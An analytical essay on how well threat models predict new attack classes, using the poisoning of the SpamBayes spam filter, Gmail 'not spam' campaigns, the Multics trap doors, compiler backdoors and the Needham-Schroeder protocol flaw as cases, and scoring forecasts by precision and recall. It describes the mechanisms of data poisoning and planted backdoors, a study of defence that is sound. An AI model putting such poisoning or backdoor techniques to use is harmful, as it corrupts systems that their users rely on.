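# Predicting New Classes of Attack on AI from Threat Models: The Record and Its Use in Setting Priorities

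## What it means to predict an attack class

A threat model states what somebody wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers want and what access they have. Engineers mostly write threat models to decide which defences to build, but some researchers have also used them to forecast attacks. They combine an attacker, a goal and a type of access to describe attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Researchers began doing this for operating systems in the 1970s, later for network protocols and processors, and for machine learning in the mid-2000s. Some of the attacks they predicted later appeared in experiments, criminals used others, and some have not appeared at all. The proportions matter to anyone dividing a budget between proactive defence, which starts before anyone has seen the attack, and reactive defence, which starts afterwards.

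Those proportions are hard to work out because people can disagree about whether a predicted attack "came true". A spam filter that learns from its users' mail illustrates the difficulties.

### The filter and its enemies

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. It scores the words in a new message by whether they appeared mostly in spam or in legitimate mail, then combines the scores to classify the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. Because spam keeps changing, the group assumed that an organisation would retrain the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail its staff had received.

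The threat model follows from that description. The filter should protect the inbox by letting good mail in and keeping spam out. One attacker is a spammer who wants people to see an advertisement. Another is a company bidding for a contract that wants the filter to block its competitors' bids. Either may know a great deal about the victim's mail or only what language it is in. Nelson and colleagues assumed that attackers can send messages the filter will later train on, that they control the body of a message but not its headers, and that the filter always learns these messages as spam.

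A threat model also deliberately leaves some attacks and defenses out. Nelson and colleagues leave out the possibility that a user inspects the training mail and deletes the attacker's messages. *The Internet Threat Model*, part of Rescorla's book on the SSL and TLS protocols, advises designers to name the attacks they will not worry about, since those who skip this step tend to get stuck trying to counter everything. Internet engineers' standard model of 2003 excludes some attacks in this way. According to IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, it assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers but has not compromised the computers themselves.

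An attack class is a kind of attack defined by its mechanism and effect, as opposed to one exploit against one product. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, gives an example from Google. A spammer used a quirk in how Gmail displayed attachments to hide a list of reputable web domains where the spam filter would read it but the recipient would not. Bursztein classifies this as "keyword stuffing", which covers any attempt to sway a filter by adding respectable words. Someone could have derived that class from a threat model, but not the Gmail quirk.

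The larger discoveries in security are of this second sort. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* distinguishes papers that show one more exploitable bug from papers that overturn a belief. Their example of the latter is return-oriented programming. Defenders had assumed that keeping malicious code out of a machine would also prevent malicious behaviour. Researchers then showed that an attacker could produce malicious behaviour by stringing together pieces of the legitimate code already there.

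Researchers use a taxonomy to list classes systematically. Nelson and colleagues used three either-or distinctions, which members of the group had first published in 2006. The attacker either influences the training data or only sends messages to the finished filter, aims either to get spam through or to get good mail blocked, and targets either one type of message or mail in general. The first distinction is roughly the one between poisoning (attacking a model through its training data) and evasion (attacking a trained model through inputs made to be misjudged). Together, the three distinctions give eight combinations, or taxonomy cells, each of which exists whether or not anyone knows of an attack that belongs in it.

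### Deduction and incidents

Deductive threat enumeration means deriving a list of attacks from the parts of a threat model rather than from past incidents. It is often done with a questionnaire. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gave Microsoft's reviewers questions such as "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" and "Who can contribute to the data sets you're training from?" For the spam filter, the answers are "yes" and "anyone with an email account". A reviewer can infer from these answers that an attacker could poison the training data, even if nobody has seen a poisoned filter.

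The other way to anticipate attacks is to look at what attackers have done and expect more of it. People who built spam filters worked this way for years. *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (Zdziarski, 2008) describes machine learning against spam as having sunk into "a cat and mouse game", which the builders of statistical filters thought they had escaped. Someone who studied only the spam that got through would have seen one disguise after another and forecast more disguises. That forecast would have been correct, but it would have missed poisoning. Nelson and colleagues point out that their poisoning attack altered the filter, whereas traditional attacks altered the spam.

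Incidents can support broader generalisations than a prediction that the same attacks will continue. From Google's experience, Bursztein concludes that new attacks tend to come when a company launches a product or feature, or when the potential earnings from an attack jump. When the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, many people tried to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying. Bursztein says that Google could not have anticipated how big this would become, but that it was helped by a system it already had for detecting unusual behaviour of any kind.

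Most working threat models combine deduction with evidence from known attacks. *RFC 7624*, on mass surveillance of the internet, starts with an idealised eavesdropper, then reviews attacks that have come to light and expands the eavesdropper's assumed powers to match. Marshall and colleagues also tell reviewers to collect news stories about attacks on similar products. The label "deductive" on a published list is therefore worth checking, because an entry taken from last year's incident reports provides little evidence about whether deduction works.

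Deduction is limited too, because it only brings out what the premises already contain, a point Herley and van Oorschot take from the philosophy of science. If the threat model omits a kind of access, the attacks that use it can't be deduced from the model. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, adds that people recognise some behaviour as a flaw only in hindsight. In 2018, Google introduced a tool for cropping pictures on Android that left the cropped part in the file, so someone who had cropped a credit card number out of a photo might still be sharing it. Researchers noticed this in 2023. Apparently nobody had written down the requirement that cropping must delete the data, though it looks obvious now.

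### Four levels of evidence, two lags

Between an idea and a crime there are several degrees of proof. An attack class is *hypothesised* when somebody has argued for it on paper. It is *feasible* when researchers have shown it working in a research setting, *demonstrated* when somebody has shown it on a realistic system, for example in an exercise where hired testers play the attacker, and *realized* when a real attacker has used it. (The last three terms come from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the release notes of a public catalogue of attacks on AI.)

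The spam filter attack shows how the grades "feasible" and "demonstrated" work, and that the boundary between them can be unclear. Nelson and colleagues added messages full of ordinary words to the training mail, so that the filter came to associate those words with spam. Once such messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter was useless. The software was real and popular, but the mail came from a research archive and no organisation was relying on the filter they attacked. "Feasible" seems the safer grade, though a scorer could reasonably choose "demonstrated".

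The same paper also contains a hypothesised attack. In a single sentence, it suggests that more powerful attacks might put spam into the inbox if they could train the filter to treat an attacker's messages as legitimate mail, but it does not test this. Ten years later, Bursztein reported that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw Gmail's filter off by reporting masses of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say that any of them succeeded, but the attack counts as realized because real attackers used the method. Attackers can use a method before any researcher has published an experiment on it, so a class can reach the top level without passing through the levels in between.

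A predicted attack has two lags, one from the prediction to the first published demonstration and another from that demonstration to the first use by an attacker. A figure such as "it took nine years" is ambiguous unless we know which lag it measures. The first lag was two years between the Berkeley classification of 2006 and the SpamBayes experiment. Dates for the second lag are much less reliable. Researchers publish promptly because their careers depend on it, whereas victims may disclose an attack late or never, and criminals have no reason to announce theirs. The Gmail case is typical. Bursztein dates four campaigns but doesn't date the first such campaign, so the attacks could have begun well before 2017.

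### Scoring a list

To grade a published list of predicted attack classes, we need its date, so that we can be sure it came before the attacks, and ideally a deadline for the predictions. Each prediction has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. We then have to compare the list with all the attack classes that appeared afterwards, including those it missed.

The second requirement, that a prediction must risk being wrong, matters most. Herley and van Oorschot take it from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim had to "stick its neck out". Technology forecasters have seldom met this requirement. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against that year's measurement. It also includes a 1964 forecast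 of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can score that one without first deciding how accurate "reliable" is.

Predictions about attacks go wrong in the same way. The prediction "Learning spam filters will attract attackers" could hardly fail. An invented one that could fail is "By the end of 2010, somebody will publish an experiment in which an outsider who supplies 1% of a filter's training data makes it unusable." The SpamBayes experiment, with 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, seems to fulfil it, but this is open to dispute. "Unusable" depends on the group's judgement that at this point most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on. The 1% is also a share of messages. Measured in words, the attacker's share was far larger and the prediction fails, because the attack messages were so long. When they made up 2% of the mail, one version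 of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together.

Scoring also needs a rule for partial hits and a rule for choosing the evidence level. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit counts as half. Both figures are valid, but a forecaster who chooses between them after seeing the results can raise the reported hit rate by nine percentage points without having forecast any better.

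A list of predicted attack classes can be scored on precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of classes on the list that later appeared. *Recall* is the share of all classes that later appeared that were on the list. In an invented example, a team predicts 20 attack classes. Some years later, researchers have published working examples of 8 of them, and attackers have used 3 of those 8. Researchers have also published 5 classes that were not on the list.

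| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for publication | 8 of 20 predicted | 40% |
| Precision for use by attackers | 3 of 20 predicted | 15% |
| Recall for publication | 8 of 13 published (8 + 5) | about 62% |

The 40% figure reflects researchers' interest and the 15% figure reflects criminals' interest, so a defender with little money probably cares more about the second. The table omits recall for use because the example does not include the number of unlisted classes that attackers used, which real records often lack too.

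Precision and recall also trade off against each other. If the team had added 20 more guesses to its list, and 2 of them had each matched a different one of the 5 missed classes, recall would have risen to 10 of 13, or 77%, and precision would have fallen to 10 of 40, or 25%. A forecaster who reports only one of the two measures can always improve it by letting the other get worse.

### Four traps

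Even careful counting can mislead, most often because a broad taxonomy fits any attack afterwards. An attacker on a learning filter either influences the training data or does not, so a forecast that future attacks will do one or the other covers every case but conveys no information. Narrower categories can have the same problem. The Gmail campaigns confirmed the SpamBayes experiment if the prediction was "poisoning". But the Berkeley group had taught a filter to reject good mail, while the Gmail spammers wanted theirs to accept bad mail, which puts the two attacks in different cells of the taxonomy. The Gmail campaigns match the untested remark about mail learned as legitimate, not the specific technique of 2008. With a still looser standard, one could even count the 4chan users who, as Bursztein recounts, left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to sink CNN's app, because they too were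 trying to get legitimate content pushed aside.

The width of the classes also affects precision. In the invented example, splitting one of the 8 hits into three narrower classes raises precision from 40% (8 of 20) to 45% (10 of 22), even though no new attack has occurred. Fixing the width of each class before looking at the outcomes guards against this.

The 12 unconfirmed predictions on the invented list can't be counted as false, because they have no deadline. Herley and van Oorschot point out that we can watch a system fail but no observation can show that it is secure, so the assumption that an attacker could do something can never be refuted. A predicted attack without a deadline is therefore either confirmed or pending. Some grading schemes include a category for pending predictions. Muehlhauser (2017) describes how a panel of eight experts judged 100 technology forecasts that Herman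 Kahn and Anthony Wiener had made in 1967 for the year 2000, using a five-point scale with a grade called "Not Yet" between "Okay" and "Oops". The *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows the predictions of a well-known scenario of AI progress, has a status called "Not Yet Testable". The invented list's precision is 40% so far and could in principle still reach 100%. A deadline would make the figure final, but it would also count some attacks that are merely late as misses.

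A prediction can also cause the research that confirms it. Barreno and other members of the Berkeley group drew up the classification, and the same group then ran the experiment that filled one of its cells. The experiment is good evidence that the attack works, but weak evidence that the classification predicted which attacks other people would develop. Researchers looking for a topic are drawn to empty cells, so a widely read taxonomy will tend to fill up for that reason alone. Confirmation from outside the group therefore deserves more weight, as does use by attackers, though attackers can read papers too. A prediction may also prevent the attack it describes. Nelson and colleagues published two defences along with their attacks, and if defenders act on a warning in time, the predicted attack may never arrive, and the prediction will be counted as a miss even though it helped prevent the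 attack.

Finally, retrospectives tend to single out the predictions that came true. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible rest on anecdotes, either a few forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly. Security has plenty of both. Speakers like to open a talk with a decades-old paper that describes a modern attack, but they seldom mention the other attacks in that paper, which came to nothing. Grading every entry in a list as it was originally published avoids this bias. Forecasters sometimes do this with their own work. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reviews its forecasters' own AI 2027 scenario and reports that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted.

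### The need for a rival

We cannot tell whether a precision of 40% is good without knowing how hard the predictions were, because anyone can reach high precision by predicting things that everybody expects. The panel judged about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts accurate, which looks poor beside the 90 to 95% that, on Muehlhauser's reading, the two had expected. But Muehlhauser also points out that nobody had polled other experts in 1967 on the same 100 questions, so we do not know which forecasts were daring and which were obvious.

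Some forecasts have an obvious baseline for comparison. For a question with three possible answers, random guessing is right a third of the time. For a test score, the baseline is the score when the forecast was made. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was 60%, the starting value was 24.5% and the outcome was 72.6%, so the forecast was too low but much closer than a prediction of no change. Attack classes have no fixed set of answers and no starting value, so a forecast of them has to be compared with another forecast.

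A natural rival is the prediction that old attacks will carry over to the new system. It takes little effort to produce and is often right. Marshall and colleagues in effect supply the material for it by giving the threats in their catalogue a "traditional parallel" from ordinary computer security. They compare indiscriminate poisoning, for instance, to a denial of service by a user with legitimate access. Suppose that in the invented example a rival team had simply adapted 20 familiar attacks, and that 7 of them had later appeared, 6 of which were also on the first team's list. The deductive list would still have the higher hit rate, 40% against 35%, but the effort of deduction would have added only 2 hits, because the rival list already included the other 6 of its 8.

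Predictions made by analogy with older attacks must meet the same standard as predictions made from threat models. It is easy to say now that poisoning a spam filter is a version of an older attack, but that counts as a forecast only if someone described the parallel before the poisoning attack appeared, and specifically enough that they could have been wrong.

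## 1970–2002: forecasts from the first operating system evaluations

The first lists that can be tested against these standards came from the US military, which wanted to share its computers. By the late 1960s, one large machine could serve many people at once through terminals, some far away. Only the operating system, the program that divides a machine among its users, kept users out of each other's files. Sharing saved money, but people with different security clearances, or none, would run programs on a machine that held secrets.

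A Defense Department task force started work on computer security in 1967. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), divides the threats into accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration and physical attack, and sets physical attack aside. Many of the methods it lists under deliberate penetration are familiar today. An attacker could tap the communication lines or record the radiation that electronic equipment gives off. Someone with an illegal terminal on the line could cancel a user's sign-off signal and continue in that user's name. A system programmer could leave a *trap door*, a hidden entry point that bypasses the controls. Someone with access to a processor during its manufacture could hide a monitoring device inside it. Ware thought the most serious software risk was probably incomplete design, which leaves loopholes that the designers have not foreseen,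 and added that an attacker could mount "a deliberate search for such loopholes".

This list hardly counts as a forecast. According to a note at the front of the original edition, the report contains "no information not available in a well stocked technical library", and Ware took most of the discussion of subversion from a 1967 conference paper. The department still classified the report Confidential, mainly because it looked official. Industry at large could not normally read it until the Pentagon's research agency declassified it in 1975. This secrecy helps somewhat with scoring, because few people outside defence can have taken their ideas directly from the report before then.

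In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a second panel, working for the Air Force, narrowed the problem to the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the machine. Manufacturers had designed their systems to contain accidents, and had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for commercial customers. But several organisations had already hired "tiger teams" to break into their systems, and Anderson remarks that "none of the known tiger team efforts has failed to date". Anyone could therefore have forecast that the next system would be broken into too, but it was harder to forecast how.

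### Seven classes of attack

An appendix to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* lists seven classes of attack. By 1972, people had seen much more of some classes than of others.

| Class | What the attacker exploits | Basis in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied sharing | The operating system leaves its own data in memory that a user can read | Flaws in a working system |
| Scavenging | Nobody erases storage between one user and the next | Passwords, programs and data recovered on some systems |
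| Incomplete parameter checking | The operating system acts on addresses from a user without proper checks | Flaws in two working systems |
| Asynchronous interrupt | An interruption at the right moment makes the system skip a control | Flaws in several working systems |
| Trojan horse | Operators install a useful program that also does something hidden | Argument |
| Clandestine code change | Operators install a rigged update that looks legitimate | Argument |
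| Asynchronous attack | A transfer of data is still running when the operating system uses the same memory | Argument from known features |

Four of the seven forecasts are generalisations from flaws that testers had already found. A typical one concerned the limit of three password attempts, which several systems failed to enforce because they did not count an attempt if the user interrupted the error message. It was sensible to predict more flaws like these, but such forecasts by analogy are the baseline that any deductive list has to beat.

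Anderson seems to have reached the other three classes by argument. Trojan horses and rigged updates have both become common methods of attack, and the asynchronous attack belongs to a family that programmers now call race conditions. That record is impressive, though the classes are broad and the forecasts had no deadline. Anderson credits the Trojan horse to D. J. Edwards, a panel member from the National Security Agency, and the asynchronous attack to Major Roger Schell, who managed the study for the Air Force. Schell later became one of the two testers of Multics.

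### The unchecked address and the Morris worm

People often cite one passage of the appendix as the first description of a buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, a program copies data into a fixed-size space without checking the length, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. The passage describes an operating system function that moved small amounts of information between the system's memory and the user's. According to Anderson, the function did not adequately check where it was copying from and to, so a user could overwrite parts of the operating system's core with their own code and take control of the machine.

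The most famous early use of a buffer overflow came sixteen years later, in November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spread by itself across the internet to thousands of computers. One of the ways it broke in was by sending an overlong line to finger, a service that gave out information about a machine's users. The excess overwrote the address at which the service was due to resume work, so the machine ran the worm's code instead.

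Both attacks exploit a missing check to run the attacker's code with powers the attacker should not have, but their mechanisms differ. In the 1972 case, the user named an address and the operating system wrote there, without any overflow. In the 1988 case, the data was too long for its buffer and overflowed it. If we define an attack class by its mechanism, the passage describes a close relative of the buffer overflow rather than the buffer overflow itself.

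A better match comes three pages later, where Anderson mentions "overwriting an array with file data beyond the array boundary" as a way to break out of the programming language Fortran. An array is a block of memory with a fixed number of places, so this is an overflow in the modern sense. But Anderson mentions it in passing as a method that the testers could not use on their target, which suggests that they already knew it. So neither passage is a prediction. The sixteen years between the published description and the notorious use mostly show how long a known kind of flaw can keep appearing in new software.

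Another appendix, by the panel member Eldred Nelson, describes a "data cancer", a program that keeps generating data until legitimate users have little or nothing left to work with. Morris's worm had much the same effect because it kept reinfecting machines until they became very slow. But Nelson's program did not spread from one machine to another, so counting it as a forecast of the worm would mean broadening the class of attack to fit.

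### From suspected flaw to confirmed flaw

Tiger teams needed a way to decide where to look. Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation, another member of Anderson's panel, usually gets the credit for the *flaw hypothesis methodology*, which his colleague Richard Linde described in the 1975 paper *Operating System Penetration*. Testers first study how the system controls its users, using manuals and, if they can get it, the source code. They then list every flaw they suspect, drawing on what has gone wrong in other systems and on the assumptions the design depends on. They test each suspicion on paper where possible and otherwise on a live machine. When they confirm a flaw, they look for the general weakness behind it, which gives them new suspicions to test.

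The last step comes closest to forecasting attack classes, because it goes from one bug to a kind of bug. The other steps involve smaller forecasts about a particular machine, such as "This system does not check that value." A tester can often settle such a forecast quickly and rule it out if it is false, which rarely happens with a predicted attack class.

A method like this ought to have a hit rate, but that requires a record of the suspicions that came to nothing. Anderson gives one for a single attack. The target was a Honeywell computer whose operators knew that unrestricted programming was dangerous, so they allowed ordinary remote users only BASIC and a cut-down Fortran. The testers' first problem was to get out of Fortran and run code of their own. They considered five routes:

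- The first was to refer to a place outside an array from the main program. Tests on a similar machine elsewhere showed that Fortran checked for this.
- The second and third were to overrun an array with data from a file, and to give a false position in an array from a subroutine. The operators had removed both files and subroutines.
- The fourth used a type of jump instruction in which the program calculates its destination. Fortran checked this too.
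- The fifth used another type of jump, and there Fortran made no check.

One success in five attempts was enough for the testers to collect other users' names and passwords, which they did through an unrepaired flaw once they were outside Fortran. Five attempts are too few to generalise from, and two of the four failures were due to the operators' precautions, so they are not evidence of the software's quality. The result does show why a low success rate need not bother an attacker, who needs only one flaw. The method is limited for defenders because, as Anderson points out, a team that finds nothing can conclude only that the state of the system's security is unknown.

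### The Multics evaluation

Multics was a time-sharing system designed from 1965 with security as a main goal, and in the early 1970s it was probably the most secure operating system on the market. The Air Force wanted it for a computer centre in the Pentagon whose users' clearances ranged from none to top secret. The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen the system, but the manufacturer, Honeywell, at first declined, saying Multics was secure enough. Schell and a lieutenant, Paul Karger, set out to prove otherwise. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) covers their work from March 1972 to June 1973.

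Their threat model assumed an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. The Air Force bought computer time on the Multics machines at MIT and at Honeywell's site in Phoenix, as any customer could, and the two men used no privileged accounts on either. At MIT, any user could read the system's source code. They perfected their attacks on a third Multics machine, where mistakes would not give them away, and then broke into the MIT machine. There they altered the records of when files had last changed, which were the system's main means of detecting an intruder. They also decrypted passwords. Both men had earlier helped develop Multics at MIT. This gave them no special access, but an attacker without that experience would presumably have needed longer.

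The evaluators cared less about the flaws they found than about what an attacker could do after getting in. An intruder who has changed the operating system can return even after the original flaw is repaired, so the evaluators planted trap doors. They put the first in the version of Multics for Honeywell's older processor, the 645. It required a secret key, so that nobody would trigger it by accident or in testing. Honeywell was phasing out the 645 and never distributed this version.

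Karger and Schell put the second trap door into the copy of Multics at MIT on which developers were preparing the system for the new processor, the 6180. It was harmless unless somebody changed one instruction. Honeywell's quality checks missed it, and the company shipped it to customers with the rest of the system. Karger and Schell confirmed that it had reached the Pentagon's machine. They left a brief hint about it in their report, but nobody found it for roughly another year, until an odd error message turned up during an intensive security audit at a General Motors site.

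Tampering with a vendor's software therefore counts as *demonstrated* on the scale of evidence used here. The test was very realistic, since the vendor, the shipping process and the customers were all real. Karger and Schell hypothesised other ways of getting a trap door into a system without demonstrating them, and these were the attacks they later came back to grade.

### Four predictions and their outcomes

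In 2002, Karger and Schell reprinted their report with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later*. They wrote that the further attacks they had hypothesised "have unfortunately all come true", and they discussed four such attacks.

**Malicious developers.** The prediction was that software developers would put hidden code in their products. Karger and Schell cite products with secret back doors for the developer, and "Easter eggs", jokes that programmers hide in commercial software and that appear when the user does something unlikely. Most Easter eggs are added without managers' permission, which shows that unauthorised code can get past testing, but their authors mean no harm, so only the back doors count as real hits. The commentary gives no dates for them, so neither lag can be calculated. Four years before the Multics report, Ware had already described trap doors planted by system programmers.

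**Tampering in distribution.** This attack had been predicted by 1972, when Anderson described rigged updates, and the Multics trap door demonstrated it within two years. As examples of real attacks, Karger and Schell mention bogus e-mails and downloads that pose as updates, but these are ordinary Trojan horses that leave the vendor's own distribution untouched. Their other example does fit the prediction. In the summer of 2002 an intruder replaced copies of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, on the project's own server. Somebody had already done the same to a security tool called TCP Wrappers in January 1999. The first real attack therefore came at most about 25 years after the demonstration, and sooner if earlier cases went unnoticed.

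The largest known case became public in December 2020. Intruders had broken into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and hidden a back door in its official updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

**Boot-time malware.** The 1974 report also predicted trap doors that would enter a system during installation or startup. Karger and Schell cite boot-sector viruses as an example. These sit in the part of a disk that a computer reads first, and one of them, Elk Cloner, was spreading among Apple II computers by 1982. They match the prediction well in where the code hides and when it runs, but they also copy themselves from disk to disk, which a trap door doesn't have to do.

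The **compiler trap door** was the most specific and most surprising of the four. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can carry out. The trap doors in Multics were changes to the translated version, so a suspicious customer could in principle remove them by recompiling the source code, which the Pentagon's contract obliged Honeywell to supply for that purpose. But the report pointed out that an attacker could put the trap door into the compiler. The altered compiler would add a trap door to the operating system whenever it translated it, without any trace in the source code. It would also recognise when it was translating a new version of itself and add the same alteration, so a customer could read every line of source code, recompile everything and still have the trap door.

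Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in a Turing Award lecture published in 1984. The lag from prediction to published demonstration was ten years. Real attackers took far longer, and what they did was simpler:

- In August 2009 antivirus companies found W32/Induc, a virus that looked for the programming tool Delphi and altered a standard library, so that every program compiled on that machine carried the virus. It did nothing except spread.
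- In September 2015 researchers found XcodeGhost. Somebody had put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing apps, on Chinese file-sharing sites. Developers who used them unknowingly built malicious code into their apps, some of which reached Apple's App Store.
- The SolarWinds intruders left the compiler alone. Their program waited until the company was compiling its product, then swapped in a different source file for as long as that took.

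All three produced infected programs from clean source code, the effect Karger and Schell had described, but none used a compiler that recognised itself. Induc came closest to preserving itself, but it spread as viruses usually do, when another developer ran an infected program. If the class is defined broadly as attacks through the tools that build software, it was realized 25 years after Thompson's paper, but these three cases don't show that the self-preserving compiler of 1974 went beyond a demonstration.

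| Prediction | From prediction to published demonstration | From demonstration to known use by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious developers | No date | No date |
| Tampering in distribution | Under 2 years (1972 to 1974) | At most about 25 years (1974 to 1999) |
| Boot-time malware | No separate demonstration; 8 years from prediction to first use (1974 to 1982) | |
| Compiler trap door | 10 years (1974 to 1984) | 25 years (1984 to 2009), for the broad class only |

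### How much credit they deserve

The score of four out of four, a precision of 100%, depends on the authors' own judgments. They picked the predictions, chose the evidence and decided what counted as a match, and they were generous in counting the Easter eggs and the bogus updates. They were also making a case for rebuilding the industry's systems around a *security kernel*, a small core whose correctness can be verified, and one of the examples they recommended was a kernel that Schell had helped to design. By the stricter standard of use by a real attacker, the score in 2002 was three out of four, because the only compiler trap door they could cite was Thompson's.

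Thompson's example also doesn't independently confirm the prediction, because in the lecture he credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which was the Multics report. The later cases fit the prediction less well but are stronger evidence, because people who wanted to infect other people's software had practical reasons to attack the tools that build it.

Karger and Schell were less accurate about who the attackers would be. They recall expecting foreign spies to come first, with defence as the main target, and commercial attackers to follow. In the public record the order is closer to the reverse. A schoolboy wrote Elk Cloner, a student wrote the 1988 worm, and one of the commentary's examples from 2002 is software that diverted sales commissions from websites. The major espionage case, SolarWinds, came 46 years after the report. Spies try to stay out of the public record, so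 the forecast may have been more accurate than it looks. Still, a defender who relied on it would have protected the Pentagon before universities and businesses.

Karger and Schell make the commentary's boldest claim about recall when they write that "few, if any, fundamentally new vulnerabilities are evident today", which would mean that people had understood nearly all the important classes by 1974. They do not list the classes that had appeared since, so the claim can't be checked as it stands, and its truth depends heavily on what counts as "fundamentally" new. For example, a hacker described SQL injection in the magazine *Phrack* in 1998. An attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. This could be classed as Anderson's incomplete parameter checking, since in both cases a system trusts user input. But Anderson's page is about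 memory addresses, and nobody who read it would have known to protect a web form.

In 2002 the buffer overflow was one of the most common ways of breaking into a computer, but Multics had hardly suffered from it. Karger and Schell explain that the Multics programming language made programmers declare a maximum length for every string, and that the hardware would not run data as code. The class was old, as Anderson's remark about arrays shows, but a forecast based only on the flaws of Multics would have badly underrated it, because the systems that became dominant lacked those protections. The commentary calls the hardware rule "a very effective countermeasure", which was true against the overflows of the time, but return-oriented programming later got around it by using only code already in the machine.

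Karger and Schell ended with a forecast that, unusually, has a deadline: 2032. They thought it "unthinkable" that another thirty years would pass without either effective security in ordinary products or "horrific cyber disasters" that robbed society of much of the value of computers. Judging the forecast will require deciding how bad a disaster must be to count as horrific.

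## From 1995: protocol checkers, STRIDE and how complete their lists are

Anderson's panel and the Multics testers wrote their lists from experience and argument, and other people with the same facts might have written different ones. From the mid-1990s, two groups tried to turn this work into a procedure that anyone could repeat. Researchers who studied network protocols had computers search through everything an attacker could do. Engineers at Microsoft wrote a method for people to follow, based on a diagram and a checklist. To measure how much such a procedure misses, we need a complete list to compare it with, and it is not obvious where to get one.

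### The attacker on the network

A cryptographic protocol is an agreed sequence of messages that lets two computers do something securely, such as verify each other's identity. A program that searches for attacks on a protocol needs an exact account of the attacker's powers. Most researchers start from the account Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. The Dolev–Yao attacker completely controls the network but cannot break encryption.

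In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe describes such an intruder as able to see, stop or replay any message, even one it cannot decrypt, and to compose new messages from what it has learned. The intruder is also an ordinary user of the network, so honest users may contact it themselves. Lowe also assumes that nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message without the right key. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that researchers assume perfect encryption because no protocol could be secure without it, and because they are looking for attacks that don't depend on breaking it.

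### A flaw that lasted seventeen years

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their protocol in 1978. It uses public-key encryption, which lets anybody encrypt a message for Bob that only Bob can decrypt. If we leave out the steps in which the two sides look up each other's keys, the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice encrypts her name and a new random number for Bob, and sends him the result.
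2. Bob decrypts it, adds a random number of his own, encrypts both numbers for Alice and sends them back.
3. Alice decrypts them, encrypts Bob's number for him and returns it.

When Alice sees her own number again, she rightly concludes that she is talking to Bob, because nobody else could have read it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice when his number comes back, but he can be wrong.

Suppose Alice starts a session with Mallory, a legitimate user with bad intentions. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts the contents for Bob and sends them to him in Alice's name. Bob encrypts his reply for Alice, so Mallory cannot read it but can pass it on to her. Alice takes it for the reply she was expecting from Mallory, decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Mallory, who uses it to complete the exchange with Bob. Bob now believes he has a session with Alice, who never contacted him.

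Lowe looked for such attacks with FDR, a general-purpose program that goes through every possible sequence of events to check whether a system can behave in ways it should not. The requirement was that Bob must never accept a session with Alice unless Alice has started one with Bob. FDR found a sequence of eight events after which Bob accepted a session with Alice that she had not started with him. Lowe had already published the attack in 1995, so this was not a blind test. Other programs had been used in this way before FDR. Meadows writes in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that most of the early work in the field went into special-purpose tools, and she ran one of these, the NRL Protocol Analyzer, on the same protocol for comparison.

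The flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, although the protocol is short and experts had studied it closely. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a proof that it worked. Lowe calls that proof incorrect, but the three had said that their method did not deal with untrustworthy participants, and the attack needs one. The attack was found once the threat model gave the attacker an account on the system, as Anderson's had done for operating systems in 1972. An earlier attack on the full protocol, which Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published in 1981, also depended on a new premise, that an intruder might have obtained an old key and could pass it off as current. In both cases the hard part was thinking of the premise, and the attack followed from it in a few steps.

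### What an exhaustive search guarantees

The repair was simply to have Bob include his own name in the second message. Alice, who is expecting Mallory's name, then notices the mismatch and stops. When Lowe ran FDR on the corrected protocol, it found no attack.

That result covered only a small system with one Alice, one Bob and one intruder, where Alice and Bob could each take part in a single run. A larger system might have allowed other attacks, so Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one. The search and the proof together rule out every attack that the model can express. Recall inside the model is therefore 100%, which nobody could have claimed for Anderson's seven classes. Precision is just as high, because for each attack the program gives a sequence of steps that a person can check. A typical test took less than two minutes.

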